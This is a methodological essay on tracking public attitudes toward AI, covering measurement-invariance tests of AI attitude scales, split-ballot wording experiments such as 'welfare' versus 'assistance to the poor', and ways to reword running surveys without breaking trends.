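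Their stated limit for a fall in CFI was 0.010. CFI fell by 0.012 at the intercept step of the general version and by 0.019 at the loading step of the other version. They counted both steps as passed by citing a looser limit of 0.010 to 0.020 in the results. The chi-square tests found no significant difference, but with 153 people in one group they could have missed a moderate one. Fear of job losses is also only loosely related to fear that the models will destroy humankind, so it is doubtful whether the three fear questions measure one thing.

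The study is more useful for showing what happens when only the referent changes, which it was not designed to test. It can show this because the same 576 people also answered the original ATAI questions about AI.

| Statement (0 to 10) | About AI | About language models | About the model I use most |
|---|---|---|---|
| I fear it | 2.47 | 1.80 | 1.88 |
| It will destroy humankind | 1.49 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
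| It will cause job losses | 4.45 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| I trust it | 7.27 | 7.46 | 7.56 |

On each of the three fear statements, the same people were more fearful of AI than of language models. If respondents in a tracking survey began to take "AI" to mean language models, their fear would seem to fall by up to two-thirds of a point. Everyone in this sample used language models, and people who avoid language models might well fear them more than AI.

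ATTARI-WHE has also done well in comparisons between groups. In *An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, Gnambs, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested it on 1,083 Germans in May 2024 and compared people by sex, age, education and employment. No intercept differed by more than about a fifth of a standard deviation, which they consider negligible. But one loading differed substantially between part-time and full-time workers.

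### The few tests across time

The clearest test between waves is of a scale that measures *self-efficacy*, a belief about oneself, rather than attitudes toward AI. In *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide*, Oksanen, Osma and colleagues asked people how confident they are that they can learn to use new AI technologies. A person can be confident about learning to use chatbots and still have a negative attitude toward them.

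The study includes 20,173 observations from 12 countries in 2024 and 2025, but only Finnish workers took part in the test across time. Of these workers, 2,109 answered in August and September 2024, and 1,680 answered between February and April 2025. CFI stayed at 0.994 at every step, so the scale worked the same way both times. However, six months is a short interval, and ChatGPT was already well known when it began.

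Oksanen and colleagues could probably run the test that trackers need. Their published invariance test covers only the confidence scale, but they also measured attitudes with four favorable GAAIS statements. The workers must have answered those statements in both waves, because the study relates changes in their attitudes to changes in their confidence.

Filippi, Vaglio and Motyl (2026), in *Integrating Generative AI in Engineering Education*, claim "temporal stability" for five scales about generative AI. They gave the same questionnaire to 58 engineering students at the University of Udine in 2023–24 and to 48 others a year later. Their evidence is *Cronbach's alpha*, which measures how closely the answers to a scale's questions correlate within one wave. Alpha for the attitude scale was 0.89 and then 0.86. For the scale on fairness and ethics, it was low in both years and fell from 0.47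 to 0.33. Alpha also cannot detect a shift in intercepts, because it would have been the same if every student in the second wave had answered one point higher on every question.

A retest correlation has the same weakness. Stein and colleagues gave ATTARI-12 to 150 German students twice, about a month apart, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80. The students therefore kept roughly the same order, from most to least favorable, but the correlation would be the same if every student's second score were one point higher.

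A panel run by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Tübingen has a better design for this purpose. According to its last questionnaire, *AI Trends_Wave6*, the panel surveyed Americans six times about their use and perceptions of AI. The questionnaire defines AI as language-based systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, along with assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Respondents name their favorite system, and later questions use that name, such as when asking whether the system is accurate and trustworthy. An analyst could therefore test invariance separately among people who named ChatGPT every time and among people who switched systems. If invariance held in the first group and failed in the second, the likely reason would be the change in the system people were rating. The panel excludes anyone who neither uses such systems nor plans to, so it does not represent the general public.

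The table lists the results of the tests with reported changes in fit. The Spanish values were calculated from the study's chi-squares using the CFI formula.

| Scale | Comparison | Respondents | Fall in CFI, equal loadings | Fall in CFI, equal intercepts | Study's verdict on intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIAS-4 | Poland, UK, US | 1,041 | 0.003 | 0.025 | Failed |
| AIAS-4 | Spanish men and women | 407 | 0.000 | 0.011 | Failed |
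| Language models in general | Lighter and heavier users | 576 | 0.006 | 0.012 | Held |
| Most-used language model | Lighter and heavier users | 576 | 0.019 | None | Held |
| AI learning self-efficacy | 12 countries | 13,796 | 0.001 | 0.009 | Held |
| AI learning self-efficacy | Finnish workers, six months apart | 2,109 and 1,680 | 0.000 | 0.000 | Held |

A fall of 0.011 counted as a failure in Spain, but a fall of 0.012 counted as a pass in China, so the size of the fall is more informative than whether the scale passed or failed.

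None of these comparisons spans the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. GAAIS and ATAI both predate it, so a researcher who kept the individual answers from 2020 or 2021 could put the same statements to a similar sample today and compare the results.

### Finding the question that shifted

Suppose a scale fails between two waves. The analyst's first job is to find out which question caused it, and the usual search has four steps:

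1. Start from the model that holds all loadings and intercepts equal.
2. Let one question's intercept differ between the waves, fit the model again and note how far chi-square falls. Put the intercept back and do the same for the next question. Most programs estimate these falls without refitting and call them *modification indices*.
3. Free the intercept that gives the largest fall.
4. Repeat until the fit is about as good as it was with only the loadings equal.

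In the made-up scale from the previous section, only the intercept of "AI threatens jobs like mine" had risen, by half a point. Freeing that one intercept restores the model's fit and lowers the estimated rise in worry from 0.12 standard deviations to zero, which is correct.

Real data are seldom so clean. With many questions and small samples, the largest fall may be due to chance, and an early wrong choice affects all the later ones. An analyst with enough respondents can search in one random half of the sample and check the result in the other. It also helps to write down beforehand which questions are likely to shift, and why. The question record is still the first thing to check, because it can reveal reasons for doubt that modification indices cannot, as the translation does in the Polish case.

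### Partial invariance

A scale with some freed questions has *partial invariance*, an idea that Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén set out in 1989. A freed question stays in the model and still helps to measure how worried each person is compared with others in the same wave. But its own intercept absorbs whatever the other questions don't explain, so the estimated change between waves depends entirely on the questions still held equal across waves.

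A common rule asks for at least two of those, so that the analyst can see whether they agree.

Talik and colleagues freed a loading but not an intercept. The averages in their study allow a rough version of the latter, which is to leave out the third statement. Doing so shrinks the American lead over Poland from 0.71 to about 0.50 points, so Americans are more favorable either way. Britain leads Poland by 0.02 points with all four statements included, but Poland leads by 0.09 without the third. Both differences are well within sampling error, so this evidence does not support ranking the two countries.

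### Alignment and approximate invariance

Freeing questions one by one becomes unmanageable with many groups or waves, since a ten-question scale has 120 intercepts over twelve waves. Asparouhov and Muthén proposed *alignment* for this situation in 2014. It starts with the baseline model, in which each wave has its own loadings and intercepts, and then estimates the average attitude in each wave so that the loadings and intercepts differ as little as possible between waves overall. The method scores each difference by roughly its square root. This favors a solution with a few large differences over one with many small ones, since one difference of 0.4 scores 0.63 while four differences of 0.1 score a total of 1.26.

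With equal loadings and two waves, alignment on intercepts comes down to choosing the change in attitude, *α*, that minimizes

Σ √|*d_j* − *λ_j* × *α*|

where *d_j* is the rise in the average answer to question *j* and *λ_j* is its loading. In the made-up scale the rises are 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. At *α* = 0 the sum is 0.71, at *α* = 0.12 it is 1.57, and at *α* = 1 it is 2.62. Alignment picks zero, and nobody has to decide beforehand which question is the odd one out.

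*Approximate invariance* is another way to relax the requirement. Muthén and Asparouhov introduced it in 2012 as a Bayesian method in which the analyst states in advance how large the differences are likely to be. For example, she might assume that the difference in an intercept between waves comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so that about 95% of differences should lie within 0.2 points of zero. The method suits a scale in which every question has shifted slightly, but it handles one large shift poorly because it tends to spread that shift over all the questions. In the made-up scale, with a large sample, the estimated rise in worry would again be 0.12 standard deviations. The method would also leave a difference of 0.44 on the jobs statement, more than four times the assumed standard deviation, and the analyst should take this as a sign to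 try something else.

### Showing how much depends on the choice

These methods can give different answers from the same data, so it makes sense to report several. The table does this for two made-up cases. In the first, agreement shifts by half a point on the jobs statement only. In the second, agreement rises by half a point on all four statements. Worry does not change in either case, so the correct estimate of change is zero.

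| Method | Estimated rise in worry, one statement shifts | Estimated rise in worry, all four shift |
|---|---|---|
| Scale average, divided by the average loading | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| All intercepts equal | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Approximate invariance | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Intercept of statement 4 freed | 0 | 0.64 |
| Alignment | 0 | 0.63 |
| Statement 1 as the only anchor | 0 | 0.56 |
| Statement 4 as the only anchor | 1.00 | 1.00 |

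In the first column, two of the remedies recover the truth, and the spread from 0 to 1 shows that the result depends on one statement. In the second column, every method shows a large rise in worry that never happened, and most of them agree closely. Agreement between methods is therefore reassuring only if there is some outside reason to think that most of the questions kept their meaning.

### Does a comparison need invariance at all?

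Some researchers think invariance testing is overdone. In *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*, a paper about comparing values between countries, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue that scales with fixed end points fail these tests for a purely arithmetical reason. When a country's average is close to one end of the scale, the answers bunch up and have less room to vary together. On a yes-or-no question, for example, the standard deviation is 0.5 if half the people say yes and 0.3 if 90% do. Loadings can therefore differ between countries even when everybody understands the questions in the same way.

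The self-efficacy data fit Welzel and colleagues' argument. Of the 12 countries, Brazil and South Africa had the highest confidence, at 28.7 and 28.1 on a scale that ends at 35, and the weakest links between the five answers, though two countries don't prove much. This could also happen over time. If worry about AI grew until most people chose the strongest answer, a later wave could fail the test without any change in what the questions mean.

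Their other main argument is that failing the test does no practical harm if a country's score on a values scale still correlates with things it should be related to, such as its political institutions. This argument is hard to apply to a tracker. A survey of values may cover dozens of countries, but Pew's concern question has only six waves, and almost anything that has grown since 2021 will correlate with six rising or flat numbers.

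Meuleman and colleagues (2022) replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. They point out that models for ordered categories, which use thresholds, already deal with answers that bunch at one end. They also object to treating a scale as an index defined as the sum of its parts, as Welzel and colleagues do for values. Such an index needs a theoretical justification, and it gives up the means of checking whether the parts belong together. A pollster could define "AI concern" as the average of four particular questions and track that average. But the result would only describe answers to those four questions, and calling it a change in the public's attitude would bring back the assumption the index was supposed to avoid. Meuleman and colleagues have the better argument, at least for anyone who wants to say that people have become more worried.

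Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) raise a different objection in *Why Full, Partial, or Approximate Measurement Invariance Are Not a Prerequisite for Meaningful and Valid Group Comparisons*. They don't deny that questions shift, but they object to freeing the ones that do, because this effectively removes those questions from the comparison and makes what the scale measures depend on a statistical result. Whether a shift is a nuisance or part of what the researcher wants to know depends on the content of the question. If fear for one's job is part of worry about AI, an analyst who frees the jobs statement discards a real change in worry and reports no change.

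A researcher who accepts this can keep all the questions and add a second margin of error for the choice of questions. She treats the four statements as a sample of those she might have asked, and divides the standard deviation of the four changes by √4. School-testing programs use a similar calculation for their trends. In the made-up case with one shifted statement, the average rises by 0.125 points with a standard error of 0.125, so the rise could easily be due to the choice of statements. Among the Spanish students, men lead by 0.91 points with a standard error of 0.14, so they would probably also lead on a different set of questions. Like the other methods, this one misses a shift that affects all the statements equally. If all four answers rise by exactly half a point, the standard error is zero.

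Whether a tracker should keep the jobs statement despite this objection depends on who will read the results. A minister has to deal with people's fears for their jobs whether or not those fears are part of a general attitude toward AI, and so should want the statement kept. A psychologist studying the general attitude has good reason to set it aside, because layoffs alone could raise agreement with it.

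## Measuring the effect of a word with split-ballot experiments

A pollster can test whether a word affects answers with a *split ballot*, an experiment that randomly assigns people in one sample to different wordings of a question. Half the respondents might read "How worried are you about artificial intelligence?" while the other half read "How worried are you about chatbots?" The gap between the two halves' answers estimates the *wording effect*, the difference due to the wording alone. Unlike a test of measurement invariance, this method works for a single question, so it suits trackers such as Pew's.

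### How the design works

Because respondents are assigned a wording at random, the two groups should be alike in age, politics, experience with chatbots and everything else, apart from chance differences. They also answer in the same week and after the same earlier questions. Two separate surveys lack these safeguards. For example, the gap between Pew's results for AI's impact on "the U.S." in 2024 and on "society" in 2026 could have come from the wording or from changes during the 18 months in between. A split ballot in either survey would have shown how much the wording mattered at that date.

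The two versions should differ in only one respect, or nobody can tell which difference changed the answers. Between 2021 and 2022, Pew changed the name for AI in its concern question and also moved the definition out of the question. An experiment on both changes needs four versions, one for each combination of name and definition placement. With 500 people per version, the analyst can still compare 1,000 people who got the old name with 1,000 who got the new one, so testing the second change doesn't make the estimate for the first less precise. The experiment can give only a rough estimate of how much the effect of the name depends on the definition's placement, with a margin of error of about 8.8 points.

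For two percentages, *p_1* and *p_2*, from groups of *n_1* and *n_2* people, the 95% margin on the difference is:

1.96 × √[*p_1* × (1 − *p_1*) / *n_1* + *p_2* × (1 − *p_2*) / *n_2*]

With 1,000 people per wording and answers near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between wordings is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000), or about 4.4 points. If all 2,000 people had answered the same question, the margin on the result would have been 2.2 points. Measuring a change in the wording effect between two waves requires two groups of 1,000 in each wave, and the margin on that change is larger by a factor of √2, or about 6.2 points.

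| People per wording, in each wave | Margin on the wording effect | Margin on a change in the effect between two waves | True effect needed for an 80% chance of detecting it in one wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±6.2 | ±8.8 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | ±4.4 | ±6.2 | 6.3 |
| 2,500 | ±2.8 | ±3.9 | 4.0 |
| 5,000 | ±2.0 | ±2.8 | 2.8 |

The last column is larger than the first margin because an effect equal to the margin would reach significance only about half the time.

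Weighting makes these margins wider. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a *design effect* of 1.68 for a survey of 1,330 US adults, meaning the variance of the weighted estimates is 1.68 times what it would be in a simple random sample of the same size. Margins grow by the square root of that number, about 1.3. With 1,000 people per wording, a similar design effect would raise the margin on a wording effect from 4.4 to 5.7 points, and the margin on a change in that effect from 6.2 to 8 points.

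### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The best-known wording effect comes from the General Social Survey, which has run for decades in the United States. Respondents say whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on each problem in a list. Since 1984, random parts of the sample have been given different names for some of those problems. Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, compared answers from about 29,300 people across 15 rounds. On average, the share who answered "too little" was 43.7 percentage points lower for "welfare" than for "assistance to the poor".

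The table lists that pair and five others. Each figure is the share of respondents who answered "too little" with the usual wording minus the share who did so with the alternative.

| Usual wording | Alternative | Average gap, 1984–2004 | 1984 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 | −38.3 | −45.2 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | 26.3 | 25.7 | 22.5 |
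| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | 10.2 | 12.8 | 4.6 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | 6.4 | 16.5 | 5.4 |
| Foreign aid | Assistance to other countries | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Space exploration program | Space exploration | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 |

Replacing "foreign aid" with "assistance to other countries" has almost no effect, even though the change resembles replacing "welfare" with "assistance to the poor". Presumably Americans take the two foreign aid phrases to mean the same thing, while "welfare" makes many of them think of particular programs and recipients they dislike. The two wordings about big cities differ in another way, since one refers to solving a problem and the other only to the spending.

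The welfare gap also appears in data more recent than Smith's. In figures published by AP-NORC (2020), a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, half of Americans said the country spends too much on welfare, and six in ten said it spends too little on assistance to the poor. If a pollster had asked about welfare one year and assistance to the poor the next, the public would have appeared to change its mind.

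Even this effect depends on the rest of the question. YouGov's *Government Welfare* (2024) polled 1,110 adult citizens in June. It asked about half of them whether groups such as students, refugees and homeless people get too much or too little government "welfare", and asked the rest the same about government "assistance". According to YouGov, the choice of word made no significant difference. With about 555 people per wording, the poll could have missed a gap of a few points but is very unlikely to have missed one of 40. One likely reason is that the questions named the recipients, so respondents didn't have to infer them from the word "welfare". "Government assistance" is also a less sympathetic phrase than "assistance to the poor".

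### "Global warming" and "climate change"

The second classic result shows that a word can affect one group and not another. In *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011) asked 2,267 members of an American online panel in 2009 whether they believed that a phenomenon called either "global warming" or "climate change" had been happening. Of those who read "climate change", 74.0% at least leaned toward yes, compared with 67.7% of those who read "global warming". The difference was 6.3 points, with a margin of error of about 3.7.

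Almost all of the effect of the wording came from Republicans, of whom 60.2% believed in "climate change" and 44.0% in "global warming". Among Democrats the figures were 86.4% and 86.9%. The gap between the parties was 42.9 points with "global warming" and 26.2 with "climate change", so a tracker that switched from the first term to the second would have shown a sharp fall in polarization.

Schuldt and colleagues suggest that "global warming" implies rising temperatures, which a cold winter seems to disprove, while "climate change" fits any unusual weather. But the two versions of their question differed in more than the term, though they call them otherwise identical. The "global warming" version said that the world's temperature may have been "going up", and the "climate change" version said that it may have been "changing". The 16-point effect among Republicans therefore combines the effects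 of both differences. Separating them would have required four versions, pairing each term with each verb.

Such experiments are worth repeating because a word's effect can change over time. *Questionnaire Design Effects in Climate Change Surveys* (Schuldt, Roh and Schwarz, 2015) reports a follow-up national experiment on wording and question order, conducted in 2012 with 2,041 Democrats and Republicans, and suggests that questionnaire design may exaggerate the partisan divide. *Shifting views on “global warming” and “climate change” in the United States* (2020), a further replication, found that the term no longer affected whether people believed in the phenomenon. The term still affected what people thought caused it: they attributed "climate change" more to natural causes than they did "global warming".

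### "AI", "robots" and "computers"

Experiments on the name for AI began before ChatGPT. In their 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, Zhang and Dafoe asked people whether they agreed that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" require careful management. Each person saw only one of the three versions. Across all three, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, according to *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

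The differences between versions were small. On a scale that appears to run from −2 to 2, GovAI's *Appendix C* gives an average of 1.49 for "AI", with "AI and robots" 0.03 lower and "robots" 0.09 lower. If the wording had no effect, differences this large would still arise about one time in seven. The wording may have a small effect, but this question was poorly suited to detecting one. Agreement was already so high that a more alarming word could hardly raise the average, and few people would say that any powerful technology should be managed carelessly.

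Zhang and Dafoe also compared "don't know" answers, which ranged from 9.6% for "robots" to 13.3% for "AI and robots", a difference that chance could explain. This check is useful in any split ballot because, if one term leads more unsure people to answer "don't know", the respondents who remain in the two groups are no longer comparable.

In the same survey's test of which technologies people count as AI, the term did change the answers for nine of the ten technologies. Only social robots got similar numbers of ticks whichever term people saw. So Americans saw "AI", "automation", "machine learning" and "robotics" as meaning different things, even though they wanted AI and robots managed with about equal care.

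In another comparison, the survey asked the same people about both "AI" and "high-level machine intelligence." Support for developing the latter was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of only 0.04. Asking everyone both questions gives a much narrower margin because each person's two answers can be compared. But people who see both terms may give different answers because they assume the pollster expects them to, which is the main reason to prefer a split ballot.

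In France, Ragot, Martin and Michaud–Redon (2020) collected words related to AI from 705 people, then tested how the terms affected anxiety among another 552 (*Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*). People viewed computers more positively than robots or "new technologies". The one-page conference abstract gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Dividing 552 people among at least three terms leaves at most 184 per term on average, so the margin of error on a difference between two terms would be about a fifth of a standard deviation or more.

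Pew's 2022 rewording dropped the words "computer programs". If those words reassured Americans, as the word "computers" seems to have reassured the French, dropping them would have raised reported concern a little even if attitudes had not changed. The evidence is too indirect to justify adjusting Pew's trend, but a pollster could test the two wordings against each other.

### "Algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence"

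*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer et al., 2022) tested more terms than any other study. It looked at software that makes decisions about people, which newspapers, laws and researchers call by many names. In the first experiment, 397 people rated the properties of a system described with one of ten terms. The term changed the ratings, for example of how complex people thought the system was.

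Their second experiment, with 622 people, compared a human manager making decisions at work with a system described by six different terms. Some terms made the system seem fairer or more trustworthy than others did, mainly when its task was to evaluate employees' work. The term did not affect how able people thought the system was compared with a human, or their ratings of *procedural justice*, the fairness of the way a decision is made.

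These experiments are better at showing that terms can matter than at measuring how much any two terms differ in their effect. With ten terms, each group has about 40 people, and the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 0.44 standard deviations. Ten terms make 45 pairs, and about two of those would differ significantly by chance alone. An experiment meant for a tracker should test two or three terms on many more people.

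### Adding "AI" to a question about something else

Some experiments add a mention of AI to a question instead of changing the name used for AI. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions* (Collins and Jones, 2023) asked Americans how much they trust the people in charge of various institutions "to do what is best for society". For example, one group was told to think about "American companies" and another about "American companies that use Artificial Intelligence systems". Other groups read about other tools. Collins and Jones collected 18,758 answers in four rounds between July 2020 and April 2021, and each person answered only one question. The table gives the average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

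| Institution | No tool mentioned | "Smartphone apps" | "Machine learning algorithms" | "Artificial Intelligence systems" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.98 | 3.73 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | Not asked | Not asked | 4.02 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.53 | 3.47 | 3.34 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | Not asked | Not asked | 3.24 |

Mentioning AI lowered trust in the police by 0.80 points, in companies by 0.42 and in hospitals by 0.36. It raised trust in government agencies by about 0.2, which Collins and Jones call puzzling. They suggest that people have a vaguer idea of AI than of government and gave AI the benefit of the doubt. The increase could also be due to chance, because it was one of twelve comparisons and was only just significant.

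Researchers running a tracker cannot treat these figures as wording effects, because the two versions describe different institutions. A person who trusts the police less when they use AI is giving her opinion of police AI, which might be the same whatever the technology was called. Part of the fall comes from mentioning any tool. Compared with smartphone apps, AI lowered trust by 0.59 points for the police and 0.19 for companies. Implicit bias training lowered trust in companies even more than AI did, to 3.29.

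The comparison between "Artificial Intelligence systems" and "machine learning algorithms" comes closest to testing the name, because the two terms often describe the same software. Trust was lower with "Artificial Intelligence" by 0.25 points for the police and 0.13 for companies, both less than a third of the headline effects. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.8, a plausible value on a seven-point scale, the margin of error on each difference would be about 0.2 points, so only the difference for the police is clearly larger than chance would explain.

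Consumer research has the same limitation. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes experiments by Mesut Cicek and colleagues in which two groups read descriptions of products such as smart televisions that differed only in whether they included the term "artificial intelligence". The group that saw the term was less willing to buy, which Cicek attributes to lower "emotional trust". But people also learn from the term that the television uses AI, and some of them may not want a television that does, whatever the technology is called.

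### Experiments since ChatGPT

*The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) compared "algorithm" with "chatbot". In the first study, 115 people chose between human advice and systems under various names for predicting stock prices and judging romantic attraction. They preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" on both tasks. In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned each of 568 people one of several terms and measured how far they followed the advice.

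The usual measure of how much people follow advice is the *weight of advice*, the distance a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between her first guess and the advice. Someone who guesses 100, hears the advice 140 and settles on 120 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People gave more weight to advice from an "algorithm" than from a "chatbot", so in this case the label affected what they did as well as what they said.

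This finding may matter for trackers, because chatbots are now the most common thing Americans think of when they hear "AI". If people trust a "chatbot" less than other software, trust in "AI" could fall as more people equate AI with chatbots. However, following advice about share prices is very different from worrying about AI's effect on society. No published experiment seems to have replaced "AI" with "chatbots" in a question about worry, although that comparison would help most in interpreting the trend.

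Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, varied both how AI was described and what the system was for. The description alone barely affected trust. People trusted AI more in insurance and healthcare than in personal relationships, and trusted systems that recommend things more than systems that generate them. A tracking survey would show changes close to these larger effects if respondents began to picture a different use of AI, even if the survey kept the same name for it.

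### Why a word matters in one question and not in another

A word has the most influence when it is the respondent's main clue to what the question is about. Respondents who see "welfare" in a bare list of spending areas have only the word to go on, whereas YouGov's respondents already knew who was getting the money. By the same reasoning, "AI" should matter more in "How worried are you about AI?" than in a question about software that reads X-rays. The best-known AI trends come from questions like the first, where a change in the word's meaning distorts the trend most.

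The two words must also lead respondents to different judgments for the experiment to show an effect. If it shows none, respondents may have pictured the same thing under both names, as they probably did with "foreign aid", or they may have pictured different things and judged them alike. Asking both groups a short follow-up question about what they had in mind would distinguish these cases.

Either is less likely when people have strong opinions. Using a different name did little to change Democrats' answers in 2009. Schuldt and colleagues think this may be because Democrats had settled views about the climate, though many were also already near the top of the scale. Few Americans can have had settled views about AI in 2018. Their views may be firmer now, which would shrink wording effects, as appears to have happened with belief in climate change. But if "AI" becomes a party slogan, the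 word's effect could grow among supporters of one party while the national average barely changes.

A word's effect can also depend on the outcome measured. Langer and colleagues found effects on trust and fairness but none on how capable people thought the system was compared with a human, so a null result for one question does not show that a word has no effect on others. To learn how a term affects a tracker's concern question, researchers have to run the experiment on that question. Results about televisions or hiring software can only suggest which words to try.

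### One word at two times

A split ballot compares responses to two words at the same time. It cannot measure whether a word has changed its meaning, because that requires comparing responses to the same word in different years, and researchers cannot randomly assign respondents to different years. A pollster who finds in 2026 that "AI" worries people 20 points more than "voice assistants" does not know whether the gap appeared last year or has existed all along.

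Repeating the experiment in every wave gets closer. Take the made-up public from earlier, half of which had switched from voice assistants to chatbots by 2026, and suppose the pollster asks a random half of each sample about "voice assistants" by name:

| Wording | 2021 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 20% worried | 40% worried | +20 |
| "Voice assistants" | 20% worried | 20% worried | 0 |
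| Wording effect | 0 | 20 | +20 |

The second row shows that opinion of the old referent stayed the same, and the third shows that respondents no longer treat "AI" and "voice assistants" alike. With 1,000 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the change in the wording effect would be about 5 points, so a shift of 20 points would be clearly detectable. A shift of 4 points between two waves would be too small to distinguish from sampling error, but researchers with many waves of data can look for a steady drift in the gap.

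A growing gap still has more than one possible explanation. People may always have thought of AI as broader than voice assistants, and may have become more worried about it without changing what they mean by the word. The meaning of the comparison phrase can also change, for instance if companies build chatbots into voice assistants. If the meanings of both phrases shift together, as those of "AI" and "artificial intelligence" probably would, the gap stays the same and the experiment doesn't detect the shift. A narrow phrase that names a technology and its use, such as "facial recognition by the police", is a safer comparison for "AI" than another general term.

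When the gap between two wordings changes, it can be hard to tell which phrase's effect on answers has changed. In the General Social Survey, support for more spending on "halting the rising crime rate" fell further in the 1990s than support for more spending on "law enforcement", so the gap shrank. Smith suggests that crime was falling and more people noticed that "rising" was wrong, but adds that "law enforcement" may have come to sound better. The data fit both explanations. The gap between the survey's two wordings about drugs was 16.5 points in 1984, vanished in 1990 and 1991, and then partly returned.

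Repeating an experiment also shows how far an old estimate can be trusted. The welfare gap hardly changed in twenty years, and eight of Smith's eleven pairs showed no significant change over time. But belief in climate change stopped depending on the term used within about a decade. An experiment run today on Pew's 2021 and 2022 wordings would measure today's effect, so using it to join the two parts of the series would require assuming that the effect was the same before ChatGPT.

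A large tracker can run this experiment with little extra work. Pew already assigns its panelists at random to one of two forms, and in February 2026 it used the forms to ask each half about a different set of chatbots (full instructions in the questionnaire, Pew Research Center, 2026). If Pew had instead given each half a different wording of the same question, its 5,119 respondents would have given an estimate of the wording effect with a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points before weighting.

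One experiment provides a baseline from before ChatGPT. Collins and Jones published their data and the full wording of every question, so a researcher could ask a similar sample the same questions now, with and without the words "Artificial Intelligence systems", and see whether those words reduce trust in the police and companies more than they did in 2020 and 2021. The original rounds each aimed for only about 200 people per question, too few to compare one round with the next, but the four rounds combined have roughly 700 to 900 people for each version that mentions AI and for each version that mentions no tool.

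## Changing the wording of a running survey without losing the trend

When the meaning of a survey question shifts, keeping the wording and changing it can both spoil the trend. If the pollster keeps the old wording, the results don't show when the meaning shifted. If she changes the wording, the answers before and after no longer form one series. The second problem is easier to fix, because she knows the date of the change and can measure its effect with a split ballot.

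### Four choices

| Choice | What the trend then describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep asking about "AI" | Feelings about whatever people call AI in each wave | A new referent looks like a new attitude |
| Add a fixed definition | Feelings about AI as the pollster describes it | The description goes out of date |
| Name a system or a use | Feelings about that system or use | It may disappear, and new ones are missing |
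| Run old and new wordings together | Both, for as long as they overlap | Fewer people answer each wording |

Keeping the old term suits the minister. The psychologist gets little from it unless the pollster also asks what respondents had in mind.

A definition gives all respondents the same starting point. In its 2018 survey, GovAI told 2,000 Americans that AI means computer systems doing things that "usually require human intelligence". It then showed each person five applications, drawn at random from a list of 14 that included translation and disease diagnosis, and asked whether they supported developing AI. Of those surveyed, 41% supported it and 22% opposed it.

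Random examples, unlike a fixed list, let an analyst estimate how each example affected people's answers. About 714 people saw each application and 1,286 did not, so an analyst can check whether seeing disease diagnosis made people more favorable, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. A pollster who later wants to drop an outdated example would then know roughly how much it had affected answers.

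The definition can also become outdated. Translation used to require a human, but software now does much of it, so a respondent in 2026 may wonder whether translation still fits the definition. Adding a definition also starts a new series, unless part of the sample still gets the question without one.

Asking about a specific use of AI keeps the question's meaning more stable, but uses also change. *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* covers the first wave, in late 2021, of the British government's tracker, which the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was in charge of. In that wave, 60% of respondents said they would be comfortable with AI supporting decisions about which web pages a search engine recommends, and 38% said the same about which prisoners to release early. Respondents were told to imagine a human interpreting the AI's recommendation. Some AI systems now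 act without such a person, but a pollster who removed that detail to reflect this would be asking a new question.

How favorable the public looks also depends on which uses a survey asks about. In the tracker's 2023 wave, DSIT showed people pairs of scenarios in which the application, its benefits and its risks varied at random, and asked them to choose one from each pair. People picked a scenario about three-quarters of the time when its AI detected cancer, but only a third of the time when its AI marked homework. A pollster who averages several uses therefore has to average the same ones in every wave, and should report new ones separately.

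### Scenarios for household panels

Germany's Socio-Economic Panel has surveyed the same households every year since 1984, but such large panels have rarely included questions about AI. *The German Artificial Intelligence Experience and Attitude Survey (AIEAS)* (Gnambs, Griese and Zinn, 2026) provides questions designed for these panels. Each question describes a particular application of AI in work, healthcare or education. The questions cover whether people know of such applications, what experience they have with them, how they feel about them and whether they intend to use them.

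A made-up scenario in this style might read: "A program checks X-rays and marks places a doctor should look at again." The respondent doesn't have to decide what AI is, and she will probably picture much the same thing in 2031 as in 2026. In a panel, an analyst can also see whether people who start using an application come to like it more.

To save time, each respondent gets only some of the scenarios, a design known as *planned missingness*. If each of 3,000 respondents gets two of six scenarios at random, about 1,000 people answer each scenario and about 200 answer each of the 15 possible pairs. Since every pair occurs, an analyst can still estimate the covariances needed to test for measurement invariance, although 200 people give only a rough estimate of each.

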